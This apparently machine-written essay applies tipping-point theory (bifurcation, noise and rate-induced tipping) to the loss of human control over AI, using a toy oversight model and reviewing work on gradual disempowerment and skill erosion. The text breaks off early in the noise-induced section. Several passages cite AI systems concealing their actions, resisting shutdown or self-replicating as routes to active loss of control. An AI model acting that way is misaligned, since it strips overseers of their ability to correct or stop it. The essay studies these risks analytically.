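# Bifurcation-induced, noise-induced and rate-induced tipping as three routes to losing control of AI

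## Stable states, tipping and loss of control over AI

In everyday speech, a tipping point is the moment when a small extra push has a large and lasting effect. Dynamical-systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time under given rules, defines tipping more exactly: a system that has stayed near a stable state leaves it and does not return by itself. Climate scientists apply this mathematics to ice sheets and ocean currents, and ecologists apply it to lakes and forests. They distinguish three kinds of tipping. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a slow change in conditions removes the stable state. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push the system out of a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, the stable state still exists but shifts as conditions change, and it shifts too fast for the system to keep up.

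Human control over artificial intelligence might be a stable state of this kind. AI systems sometimes do things that nobody wanted, and developers, users and regulators notice and correct them. If that capacity to correct recovers after each disturbance, it matters what could stop it recovering, because a remedy for slow erosion may do nothing against a shock. The mathematics is solid, but its application to AI is a proposal, and it is far from obvious that control over AI works like this.

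### A ball in a landscape

A ball on hills covered in treacle never builds up momentum. It creeps downhill, faster on steeper slopes, and stops where the ground is level.

The ball's position is the *state* of the system. For a lake, the state might be the amount of algae in the water; for the oversight of AI, it might be a measure of how well oversight keeps up with what AI can do. The bottom of a valley is an *equilibrium*, a state the system would stay in if outside conditions didn't change. It is stable because a ball nudged up the side creeps back down. A hilltop is also an equilibrium, but the slightest nudge sends the ball away from it.

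A valley's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which the ball returns to that valley. The ridge at the edge of the basin is the *threshold*, beyond which the ball moves away instead of returning.

The shape of the ground can change under a *forcing*, an outside condition that varies over time and acts on the system, as warming acts on an ice sheet or growing AI capability acts on the institutions that oversee it. A forcing may make the valley shallower until, at some value of the forcing called a *critical level*, the valley and ridge meet and disappear. People often call this value a "threshold" too, which can be confusing because a threshold in this picture is a place on the ground. A hard enough kick can send the ball over the ridge even when the forcing is far from a critical level.

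A forcing can also shift the whole valley sideways without changing its depth. The valley floor is then a *moving equilibrium*. The ball follows it but always lags a little, so it sits partway up the trailing slope.

Tipping does not have to be sudden. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder et al., 2026) compares eleven cases, ranging from magnets and epidemics to lakes and segregated neighbourhoods, and finds that researchers disagree about what a tipping point must involve. Some definitions allow gradual change, while others require a self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. It treats abruptness alone as neither necessary nor sufficient, which is consistent with the mathematics of the ball, since the ball can leave its valley slowly.

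### Bifurcation, noise and rate

The three-way classification comes from *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011), a paper on climate published in a Royal Society journal in 2012. Researchers already recognised bifurcation-induced and noise-induced tipping, but rate-induced tipping had received little detailed discussion. Ashwin and colleagues aimed to show that it should be counted as a third type.

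Its starting point is an *open system*, one whose fate depends on outside inputs as well as on its present state:

dx/dt = f(x, λ(t))

Here x is the state, λ is the input (the forcing), and f is the rule that turns the two into a speed of change. When λ is fixed, the system has ordinary equilibria. When λ varies, those equilibria move or vanish. In bifurcation-induced tipping, λ passes a value at which the stable equilibrium disappears or becomes unstable (a qualitative change called a *bifurcation*), and x moves away because no stable equilibrium remains nearby. In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations carry x away from an equilibrium that remains stable. In rate-induced tipping, x fails to track an equilibrium that moves continuously. The last two require no change of stability, which is the main reason for distinguishing them from the first.

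To show that each mechanism can act alone, Ashwin and colleagues made one very simple climate model tip in each of the three ways. Its only variable is the average surface temperature of an ocean on a spherical planet. Sunlight warms the water and heat radiates away. Ice reflects sunlight, so a colder planet absorbs less and grows colder still. This feedback produces two equilibria, a stable warm one and an unstable cooler one that serves as the threshold. A planet that cools past that threshold keeps cooling towards an ice-covered state.

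In the bifurcation case, they dimmed the sunlight each year by 0.04 per cent of its starting value. The warm equilibrium and the threshold moved closer together, merged and vanished, and the temperature dropped. In the noise case, they held every parameter fixed, so the threshold did not move, and added random fluctuations that eventually carried the temperature past it.

In the rate-induced case there is no noise, and the warm equilibrium exists throughout. Only the relation between temperature and reflectivity changes, shifting from one set of values to another along an S-shaped curve. The path is chosen so that the stable and unstable equilibria never come close to merging. A parameter ρ sets the speed of the shift. At ρ = 0.18 a year the temperature lags behind its equilibrium for a while and then rejoins it, but at 0.19 a year it never does. The critical rate is about 0.185. The shift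 has the same start and end points in both runs, and its speed differs only slightly. By the curve's formula, the middle four-fifths of the shift takes about 24.4 years in the run that recovers and 23.1 years in the run that tips.

The critical rate in this demonstration is not reliable to the second decimal place. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replots it with rates of 0.16 and 0.18 and gives the critical rate as roughly 0.175, so the planet tips at 0.18, a rate it survives in the original. The mechanism is the same in both. But if two papers can differ on the critical rate of a one-variable planet whose equation is known, nobody should expect to calculate one for human institutions.

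The demonstration shows that one equation can produce all three kinds of tipping, but each run uses its own parameter values, so it doesn't show that one planet faces all three. According to the paper, the mechanisms may combine in realistic models. Later writers have proposed further categories, including phase-induced and shock-induced tipping. Krueger and colleagues raise the more awkward difficulty that the category of a real event depends on the variables and timescale the modeller chooses. For example, the release of a much more capable AI model looks like a shock on a chart that covers decades, but like a fast ramp on one that covers weeks.

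### What counts as losing control of AI

The most widely used definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a consensus assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI. Under this definition, one or more such systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly refers to there being "no clear path to regaining control". Based on what the two definitions share, loss of control here means a condition in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems and have no clear way to regain that ability.

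Other definitions are looser. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions and found no consensus. The one in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill in the United States Senate would count a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which includes many ordinary malfunctions. The stricter definitions are the useful ones for studying tipping because they consider whether control can be recovered, just as a ball inside its basin can return to its resting point and a ball outside it cannot.

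Three kinds of event need separate names.

- An *incident* is an event in which an AI system acts outside what people intended or allowed, and existing oversight then brings it back. The ball moves and returns.
- A *lasting loss* is one from which oversight does not recover by itself, though an extraordinary effort could restore it. The ball lies beyond the ridge, and someone could still carry it back.
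- An *irreversible loss* is one that no available effort can undo.

A *point of no return* is the moment after which a stated intervention can no longer bring the system back. The intervention has to be stated because a developer may be unable to withdraw a model that has spread to other people's computers, while a government could still cut power to those computers.

The distinction between lasting and irreversible loss matches the two cases in the *International AI Safety Report*'s phrase, in which recovery is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a scheme of emergency planning on this distinction. He argues that governments need containment plans for cases where recovery would be extremely costly, and that the only useful work on the impossible cases is advance preparation that would make recovery possible, even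 if still extremely costly. He adds that impossible recovery means people stay locked into whatever condition they end up in, which need not be extinction.

Stix and colleagues propose a different set of degrees: *Deviation* (some harm, easy to contain), *Bounded* loss of control (great damage, difficult but possible to contain) and *Strict* loss of control (maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction). These do not quite correspond to the incident, the lasting loss and the irreversible loss, because the Apollo scale measures severity as well as persistence. If an AI system causes a terrible accident and the authorities contain it within a week with the powers they already have, the event is grave on the Apollo scale but an incident in the landscape. If governments and firms gradually hand over their decisions to AI systems until nobody can take them back, control is lost even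 though nobody has been hurt and the harm might be hard to see at any given moment.

The literature calls this second story *passive* loss of control, in which reliance on AI erodes human oversight. In *active* loss of control, AI systems work against oversight, for instance by concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. The section on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* deals with the active kind, which according to its analysis requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against control, and a deployment that gives the opportunity. The Singapore document covers both kinds. So does the definition used here, because it applies whether the landscape changed because AI systems schemed or because they were convenient to rely on.

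Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some consider it implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on eight properties that theorists consider dangerous, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, which the paper describes as a generation behind the frontier.

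A more basic limitation of the study for present purposes is that all eight properties are properties of AI systems, not of the oversight around them. To draw the landscape, one would need to know whether that oversight recovers after a disturbance, and how large a disturbance it can recover from. Evidence that a model can deceive its evaluators bears on how large a disturbance might be, but not on whether oversight would recover from it.

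### A small model of oversight

All three kinds of tipping can occur in a model with only one state variable. The model is an illustration, and none of its numbers come from data on AI.

Let q be the oversight that current AI requires: the testing, monitoring, expertise and legal authority that would suffice to keep the systems correctable. Let s be the oversight that exists, in the same units. The *shortfall* is the difference,

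g = q − s

and a negative g is a *buffer*, oversight in excess of what is needed. (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes a similar difference between AI capabilities and society's capacity to control them, with the caution that a widening gap does not by itself establish inadequate control.)

Need grows at a steady rate r, so dq/dt = r. Supply follows

ds/dt = m − g²

where m is the fastest rate at which institutions can add oversight. Subtract the second equation from the first and the shortfall obeys

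dg/dt = r − m + g²

The oversight model is an example from Ashwin and colleagues with new labels. They study dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, with λ growing at rate r. Substituting x = −s, λ = q and μ = m gives the oversight model. The mathematics therefore carries over unchanged, and any doubt is about whether the new labels are appropriate.

The square in the supply equation reflects an assumption about how institutions behave. With m set to 1, in arbitrary units, the equation gives the following.

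| Shortfall g | Change in oversight ds/dt | What institutions do |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 | Cut back, because the surplus looks wasteful |
| −1 | 0 | Hold steady with a comfortable buffer |
| 0 | 1 | Build at full speed |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | Still build, but slowly, under strain |
| 1 | 0 | Stand still on the edge |
| 1.1 | −0.21 | Begin to erode |
| 2 | −3 | Collapse faster than they ever grew |

Institutions build up when the shortfall or surplus is small, cut back when the surplus is large, and erode when the shortfall overwhelms them.

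When need has stopped growing (r = 0), dg/dt = g² − m, which is zero at g = −√m and g = +√m. A small deviation from either point changes at a rate of 2g times its size, where g is the value at that point. At −√m this rate is negative, so deviations die away and the buffer there is a stable equilibrium, called the *controlled state*. At +√m the rate is positive and deviations grow, so this point is the threshold. The corresponding landscape is the curve V(g) = mg − g³/3, whose downhill slope at each point equals dg/dt. It has one valley, at −√m, and one ridge, at +√m, beyond which it falls without limit.

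Two runs with m = 1 show the effect of the threshold. In the first, the shortfall starts at 0.9, perhaps after some crisis has discredited half the existing safeguards. Institutions close it slowly at first, then faster, and after about 1.47 units of time it is gone and a buffer starts to form. In the second, the shortfall starts at 1.1. It grows slowly, then quickly, and becomes infinite after about 1.52 units of time. For a while the two runs would look much alike to an observer, because both systems are strained and changing slowly.

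Each route out of the controlled state corresponds to a different change in the equation. The building capacity m can decline, random disturbances can change g, or the growth rate of need, r, can rise. Any positive r shrinks the buffer, and no buffer is left once r exceeds m.

The model assumes that institutions build oversight capacity when the gap is small, trim it when the surplus is large, and lose it when overloaded. The first two assumptions are easy to believe, but the third is doubtful, and the whole model depends on it. Overload could erode capacity because inspectors with an impossible backlog resign or approve things without proper checks, and a regulator that cannot keep up may hand its checking to the systems it is supposed to check. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) offers a mathematical model of a similar process, in which human skill drops suddenly once AI performance passes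 a critical level and recovers orders of magnitude more slowly than it was lost. However, the paper presents that critical level as a hypothesis until long-term studies test it. There is also considerable evidence against erosion, since legislatures often create their strongest agencies just after a disaster. If institutions built capacity faster the further they fell behind, with no limit on their speed, the model would have no threshold and steady growth in need could never tip it. A reader who thinks that crises reliably strengthen oversight should therefore reject the model's assumption of erosion, and with it the model.

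### What the model leaves out

The single quantity g averages over differences in who has control and what they control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises most writing on the subject for never defining control, and defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, control comes at different levels and always belongs to a particular person or group. People may lose control of a detail but keep control of what matters more to them, and one group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. For example, a company might direct its AI systems perfectly well while the state can no longer direct the company. More generally, Krueger and colleagues worry that a model with few dimensions can miss dynamics that decide how a social system tips, because social systems have very many dimensions.

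A stronger objection is that there may be no threshold to find. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting loss of control from publicly available information, treats it as "a matter of degree, not a threshold event". This is partly compatible with the model, since the shortfall g also varies by degree and the threshold is only the point where recovery stops happening unaided, which may be a point at which nothing dramatic occurs. But if recovery becomes gradually harder as oversight weakens, with no level at which it gives way to further decline, then the sharp threshold at +√m is an artifact of the equation. Chin and colleagues also mention that some argue humans never had control of AI and so cannot lose it. In that case the model would not apply either, because the landscape never had a valley representing human control.

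The equation describes only how the system leaves its stable state. By the time the shortfall becomes infinite, after 1.52 units of time, the equation has stopped applying, so the infinite value is not a prediction. Ashwin and colleagues likewise regard a simpler model of theirs as unphysical once the system tips. A real society would end up somewhere, perhaps in a second stable state with little human oversight, or perhaps in one where people rebuild control on different terms. The model has no second stable state, so it cannot distinguish a lasting loss of control from an irreversible one or show how hard it would be to regain control.

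The model uses a single parameter, m, to set too many things. The value of m sets the maximum speed of building, and its square root sets both the size of the buffer and the distance to the threshold. Raising m from 1 to 4 lets institutions build four times as fast and doubles the thickness of the buffer. But a country could have a well-staffed regulator that needs five years to change a rule, or a thinly staffed, improvised one that can change course in a week, and the model can't represent either.

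The model also treats the growth of need as a given. Nobody in it responds to the shortfall by slowing AI down, though in reality that is an obvious option. Mathematicians use the parabola for convenience, because nearly every system in which a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge looks like one close to the merger. Far from the merger a system may look different, so the exact figures in the table above mean little.

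Despite these limits, the model is useful for keeping the three routes distinct, because in it each route has a definite cause and one can see what would block it. This use is modest, and the model should not be relied on for more.

### Earlier work on tipping and AI

No published work seems to apply all three kinds of tipping to the control of AI. Searches of preprints from 2025 to October 2026 found none, but they did not cover forums, blogs or the press, so an informal precedent may well exist.

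Several papers come close to applying this classification to loss of control over AI. Some combine all three kinds of tipping with machine learning, but they use AI to forecast tipping in other systems. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) defines all three kinds for that purpose, and *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers who model time series should make more use of dynamical-systems theory, works through an example of each.

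Papers on the effects of AI on society use only part of the theory. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) describes artificial general intelligence as a driver of "nonlinear regime shifts" and urges governments to look for tipping points, but does not sort them by cause. *The enrichment paradox* develops the mathematics furthest, with a critical level and a recovery slower than the loss, but its subject is human skill, and a critical level is characteristic only of bifurcation-induced tipping. Ashwin and colleagues expected that their classification might be useful in economics and the social sciences. The ideas needed to apply it to AI have all been published, but the work of combining them and checking whether they fit remains to be done.

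## Bifurcation-induced tipping: slow change that removes the controlled state

Bifurcation-induced tipping was the original meaning of "tipping point" and is now one mechanism among many (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026, *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*).

In the oversight model, the slow change is a decline in m, the fastest rate at which institutions can add oversight. This rate might fall because experienced inspectors retire and nobody trains their successors, or because an agency comes to depend on the AI systems it inspects.

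### How the controlled state disappears

Suppose the need for oversight has stopped growing, so that r = 0 and the shortfall g obeys dg/dt = g² − m. Now let m fall slowly.

| m | Controlled state | Threshold | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | merged at 0 | merged at 0 | 0 |
| below 0 | none | none | – |

As m falls from 1 to 0.25 to 0.01, the buffer shrinks from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1, and the threshold approaches it from the other side. At m = 0 the valley and the ridge merge into a flat ledge at g = 0. A ball coming down from the buffer side stops there, but the slightest push towards shortfall sends it over the edge, so no controlled state remains. When m is negative, g² − m is positive for every g, so the ledge disappears and the shortfall grows from any starting point. A negative m means that institutions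 lose more oversight than they can add, even when they do their best.

Mathematicians call this merger a *fold bifurcation* (or saddle-node bifurcation), and m = 0 is the critical level. The buffer is the square root of m, so most of its decline comes late. It shrinks by about 0.05 as m falls from 1 to 0.9, and by about 0.32 as m falls from 0.1 to 0. The system also recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches the fold.

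Crossing the critical level need not have an immediately noticeable effect. Suppose m falls from 0.01 to −0.01 while the buffer is 0.1. The shortfall takes about 7.9 units of time to reach zero and 22.6 to reach 1, then goes to infinity in about one more. Raising m to 1 still rescues the system as long as the shortfall is below 1, so the point of no return for that intervention comes about 22.6 units after m crosses the critical level. Raising m to only 0.25 works until the shortfall reaches 0.5, at about 21.6 units, so making the intervention four times stronger adds only about one unit of time in which to act.

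A single number for the critical level is an idealisation. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) explains that a tipping *point* implies one state variable and one driver, and that in real cases it is better to think of tipping lines, which random variation blurs. For example, the critical level of reliance on AI would presumably be higher in a country with many trained inspectors than in a country with few.

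### Why restoring the old conditions may not be enough

Suppose that m has fallen below zero, the shortfall has grown to 1.5, and a government then restores m to its original value of 1. The controlled state at −1 exists again, but the shortfall is above the threshold of 1, so it keeps growing at a rate of 1.5² − 1 = 1.25. To reverse this growth, the government would have to raise m above 2.25. At a shortfall of 3, it would have to raise m above 9. Alternatively, it could cut the shortfall directly to below 1, for instance by withdrawing enough AI systems to reduce the amount of oversight needed.

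This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. In its full form, a system has two stable states and two critical levels, one at which it leaves the original state and another at which it returns. *Below the Surface* (2026) applies the idea to science as a social institution, and describes recovery from collapse as requiring the driver to be reversed well past the point where the collapse began. A system with hysteresis can recover, though often by a long route, whereas in a ratchet damage only accumulates. Hysteresis by itself therefore implies a lasting loss of control but not an irreversible one.

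### From reliance on AI to a critical level

The argument that human control over AI could go this way has roughly four steps.

1. Reliance on AI rises slowly, over years, as systems become cheaper and better than people at more tasks.
2. Reliance weakens people's ability to oversee AI, because they lose the skills, the staff or the bargaining power that oversight takes.
3. The weakening feeds on itself, since people who are less able to do without AI rely on it more.
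4. Therefore, some level of reliance exists beyond which the controlled state disappears.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for the first three. It observes that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well, and attributes this partly to deliberate control, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly to their dependence on people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does that work instead, firms and governments no longer depend on people for it, and lose a reason to treat them well that no law had to create. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

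In one of their self-reinforcing loops, firms and workers who expect a task to be automated stop investing in the human skill, which makes automation more attractive. In another, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and then replace more workers. Attempts to repair the damage can also backfire. If a state taxes AI profits to support citizens who no longer earn wages, it solves an economic problem but makes those citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on them.

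Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but they don't claim that a critical level exists. They list what the key thresholds or tipping points might be as a question for future research.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, does make that claim. She contrasts the usual picture of a sudden AI takeover with an "accumulative" one, in which lesser harms such as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic instability compound each other and pass critical thresholds. She leaves it to other work to set values for those thresholds. Her account is also not a pure case of bifurcation, because a shock starts the collapse. In her 2035 scenario, years of erosion leave society fragile, and then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. In the landscape, erosion has brought the ridge close to the valley, and the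 shock throws the ball over it while the valley still exists.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three. Suppose that each unit of oversight capacity lost causes the loss of another half unit, perhaps because colleagues resign when the workload rises. The total loss is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so the feedback only doubles the damage. The sum grows without limit only if each unit lost causes the loss of at least one more. A critical level therefore exists only if, at some level of reliance, the feedback becomes strong enough to cancel the forces of recovery. Most writing on gradual loss of control describes a process that reinforces itself but doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough for it to tip.

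### A model of skill and delegation

To get from feedback to a critical level, someone has to write the feedback down. *The enrichment paradox*, by the engineers Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, does this for human skill. Their model has two variables: H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The first equation is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

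People learn by doing the tasks they have kept, which is why the first term contains 1 − D. They learn faster if they already know something, and they stop improving as they approach full competence. The small number ε, usually 0.01, allows somebody with no skill to begin again. The second term is forgetting, which grows with delegation. The second equation is

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

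Here K is the capability of AI on the same scale as H. Delegation rises when AI is better than people, and it also rises because others are delegating, which is the δ term. (This is the form for a population in which everyone is alike.)

The two equations form the kind of loop described in the third step. A fall in H widens the gap K − H, which raises D, and a higher D lowers H further. For K below 1, the model has two stable states: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. An unstable state lies on the boundary between their basins of attraction.

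Park, Kim and Han estimated the forgetting rate β from four earlier studies. Bastani and colleagues tested students who used GPT-4, Budzyn and colleagues followed endoscopists who used AI to find growths in the colon, Dahmani and Bohbot studied drivers' use of satellite navigation, and Casner and Schooler tested airline pilots.

| Skill | Decline | Period of reliance | Fitted forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
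| Unassisted exam performance | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 a session |
| Finding growths without AI | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 a week |
| Spatial memory | about 30% | 36 months | 0.010 a month |
| Pilots' situational awareness | 38% | about 240 months | 0.002 a month |

Each row fits one number to one measurement, so the fit could not have failed, as the paper acknowledges. Some of the measurements are indirect. The figure for spatial memory comes from a correlation, and the one for pilots is the share who failed a set of tasks, which the paper treats as an average loss of skill. The paper's estimate that the rates span a factor of about 25 compares rates per session with rates per month. In the same units, the endoscopists' rate is about 0.09 a month, over forty times the pilots'.

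Still, these studies are decent evidence for the second step of the argument, at least for individual skills. The endoscopist study is the most relevant, because a doctor who has become worse at finding growths is less able to notice when the AI misses one. The student study also suggests a way to avoid losing skills, since a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers produced no decline in exam performance.

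The broadest test uses PISA, the international school tests run by the OECD. The average mathematics score fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park, Kim and Han fitted their first equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. With three parameters, the equation accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation. Fitting a separate straight line to each country accounted for slightly more, 98.1 per cent, but required 30 parameters. The equation scored better on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters.

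None of this tests for collapse. The fit takes delegation from the data, so it does not use the second equation or the feedback loop. The scores cover a period of mild decline in which no country collapsed, and the paper places that decline in the model's safe region. Internet adoption is also not the same as reliance on AI. Curricula changed and the pandemic occurred in the same years, and the paper does not claim to show causation.

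### Where the figure of 0.85 comes from

Park, Kim and Han's main result is a critical AI capability (K) of about 0.85. They simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, running the simulation 50 times at each of 50 values of K. Average human capability stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, then falls to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They place the threshold where this drop is steepest, and changing the model's other parameters moves it only between about 0.82 and 0.92.

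The equations alone give a different result. The fully skilled state remains stable for every K below 1, and H stays at 1 in that state, so skill doesn't erode. At K = 1 the skilled state meets the unstable state and the two exchange stability. This is a *transcritical* bifurcation, unlike a fold, in which both states vanish. The result is also close to an assumption, because the model has people delegate whenever AI is better than they are, and 1 is the most skill anyone can have. Once K exceeds 1, nothing in the model limits delegation.

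Park, Kim and Han attribute the gap between 0.85 and 1 to random fluctuations that push people out of the skilled basin before it disappears, which they compare to noise-induced tipping. The starting position seems to matter as well. At K = 0.85 and the paper's baseline rates, the unstable state lies at about H = 0.94 and D = 0.09. The simulated people start at about H = 0.8 and D = 0.1, and from there the equations lead to full dependence even without noise. The comparison is rough because the simulation, unlike the equations, limits the range of tasks AI can do and lets AI fail occasionally. A critical level in the strict sense removes the stable state wherever the system is. The figure of 0.85 seems specific to this population, which began with some skill missing and some tasks already delegated.

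If the figure is taken at face value, society passed it long ago. The paper measures K by dividing AI scores by those of human experts on four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. K is 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. A stricter reading of GPT-4's bar exam result lowers its K to 0.83, which moves the estimated crossing about a year later.

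One possible explanation is that the collapse has begun but is slow. A skill that decays at the pilots' rate would barely have declined by now, while one that decays at the endoscopists' rate should lose nine-tenths of its level in about 27 months of full delegation, which researchers could check. Another is that test scores overstate what AI can take over in practice, a possibility acknowledged in the paper, in which case the current value of K is unknown. This second explanation seems more likely, because four written exams leave out most of what a job involves.

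The claim of irreversibility is also weaker than it looks. The paper's supplement puts the time for skill to climb from zero to half, after people give up AI entirely, at about 2,000 time units, while the main text gives a recovery time of 77.8. Solving the equation with the stated values gives about 92. A climb from zero to full skill would take 2,000 units if relearning stayed at its initial speed, but in the model it speeds up as skill returns. Under full delegation, skill falls from full to half in about 23 units, so recovery takes about four times as long as the loss. The harder part is going without AI for that long, since anyone who resumes delegating while AI is still better than they are will lose skill again.

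Practice helps, though less than the abstract suggests. At K = 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises their final capability by 92 per cent, from 0.159 to 0.305, but they still lose over two-thirds of their capability.

### A model with a true fold

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, has a model that does contain a fold. Its variable z is adaptive capacity, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. People maintain it by exploring: diagnosing a fault themselves, trying alternatives, revising. With e for the amount of exploration and Battu's illustrative values, the equation is

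dz/dt = 4e z²(1 − z) − (1 − e)z

Capacity grows through exploration and decays without it. AI use a, also between 0 and 1, displaces exploration according to e = 0.85 − 0.6a. With no AI, the stable state is at z = 0.95 and the threshold is at 0.05. At a = 0.5 they are at 0.71 and 0.29. At a = 0.583 they merge at 0.5 and vanish, and capacity then falls towards zero from any starting point. This is the same sequence as in the oversight model, with reliance on AI as the driver.

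The critical values 0.583 and 0.85 are not comparable, because Battu's 0.583 measures how intensively people use AI, while 0.85 measures how good AI is. Battu also says that his values are illustrations, not estimates. Small changes to them remove the critical level altogether. If AI displaced half as much exploration, the merger would need a = 1.17, which is more than full use.

The fold also depends on z being squared. Battu assumes that a weak capability is disproportionately hard to rebuild, because the mentors, routines and institutional memory needed to rebuild it have also been lost. With z in place of z², capacity declines smoothly to 0.25 at full AI use and recovers when AI is withdrawn. Whether a critical level exists thus depends on how much harder it is to rebuild a skill when few people still have it, which could be measured. Battu proposes bringing groups to the same level of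 AI use through different histories and testing whether they perform differently on new problems; if they don't, the model is unnecessary.

His model also shows hysteresis. In a simulated run, AI use rises to its maximum, stays there for a while and returns to zero, but capacity does not recover. With no AI use, however, the threshold for recovery is 0.05, so a society that stopped using AI with a tenth of its capacity left would recover completely. At these values, hysteresis prevents recovery only when almost no capacity remains. This is more hopeful than the paper's tone, but it assumes that people can stop using AI at will, which Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt.

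### Would people let it happen?

In all of these accounts, people mostly go along with the decline. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that real societies don't behave like that. His main examples are Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, who he argues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects opposing blocs to form, one living off AI and one harmed by it, and he expects the United States, Europe and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ. He also thinks resistance may begin before AI arrives, provoked by what people expect of it.

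These accounts include some feedback that resists the decline, so the charge that they contain only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss at some length how strikes, boycotts, elections and the threat of revolt now constrain institutions. Kasirzadeh mentions in a footnote a point at which negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process, and says that models of such feedback have yet to be built. But Jedlička is right that neither estimates how strong the resistance would be. Without such an estimate, nobody can say that the decline reaches a critical level.

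Suppose the oversight model is changed so that society pulls AI back in proportion to the shortfall, with dq/dt = −kg, where k is the strength of the pushback. The shortfall then obeys dg/dt = g² − kg − m. With k = 1, the critical level moves from m = 0 to m = −0.25, and at m = 1 the threshold moves from 1 to about 1.62. Society can now survive a period in which its institutions lose capacity on balance. But the fold remains, because g² outgrows kg when the shortfall is large. To remove it, the pushback would have to grow at least as fast as the erosion, however large the shortfall became.

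The best reply to Jedlička is that k is unlikely to stay constant. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a revolt often succeeds because soldiers refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI removes these dependencies by doing the work and by automating the police and the army. If k falls from 1 to 0.2, the critical level moves back from −0.25 to −0.01, and nearly all of the protection is lost. Historical precedents are a doubtful guide here, because the machine-breakers' employers still needed workers afterwards.

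The reply assumes that people resist only after they have lost their leverage, and Jedlička's suggestion that they may act on expectations is a serious objection. Countries would also lose their leverage at different times, and one that kept its inspectors and skills could help others rebuild theirs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't, and so lose influence over the outcome. Jedlička concedes that a suppressed revolt can entrench what it opposed, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. If they did, k might be small by the time people revolted.

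## Noise-induced tipping: shocks that push society out of the controlled state

Random disturbances can also push a society over the threshold and out of the controlled state while that state is still stable. In the oversight model, noise-induced tipping occurs when random shaking pushes the ball over the ridge while m stays at 1 and r at 0, which keeps the valley at −1 and the ridge at 1.

Noise-induced tipping also differs from a fold in how the system can recover. If a fold has removed the valley, a ball carried back to its old place rolls away again. After noise-induced tipping the valley is still there, so a government that manages to cut the shortfall below 1 has nothing else to repair.

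### How long a shaken ball stays in its valley

With noise added, the shortfall obeys

dg = (g² − m)dt + σ dW

The first term is the old slope. In the second, W is Brownian motion, the standard mathematical form of random jitter, whose pushes are equally likely in either direction and independent from one moment to the next. The number σ sets their strength. One unit of time is a model year. With σ = 0.6, a typical year's pushes would move the shortfall by about 0.6 if nothing opposed them. Because the slope opposes them, g wanders around −1 with a standard deviation of only about 0.3. The ridge is 2 away from −1, or nearly seven standard deviations.

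Ashwin and colleagues trace this kind of model to the climate scientist Klaus Hasselmann, who treated fast-changing weather as random forcing on the slowly changing climate. In AI oversight, the weather would correspond to routine malfunctions, leaks and scandals, and the climate to the capacity of institutions, which changes over years.

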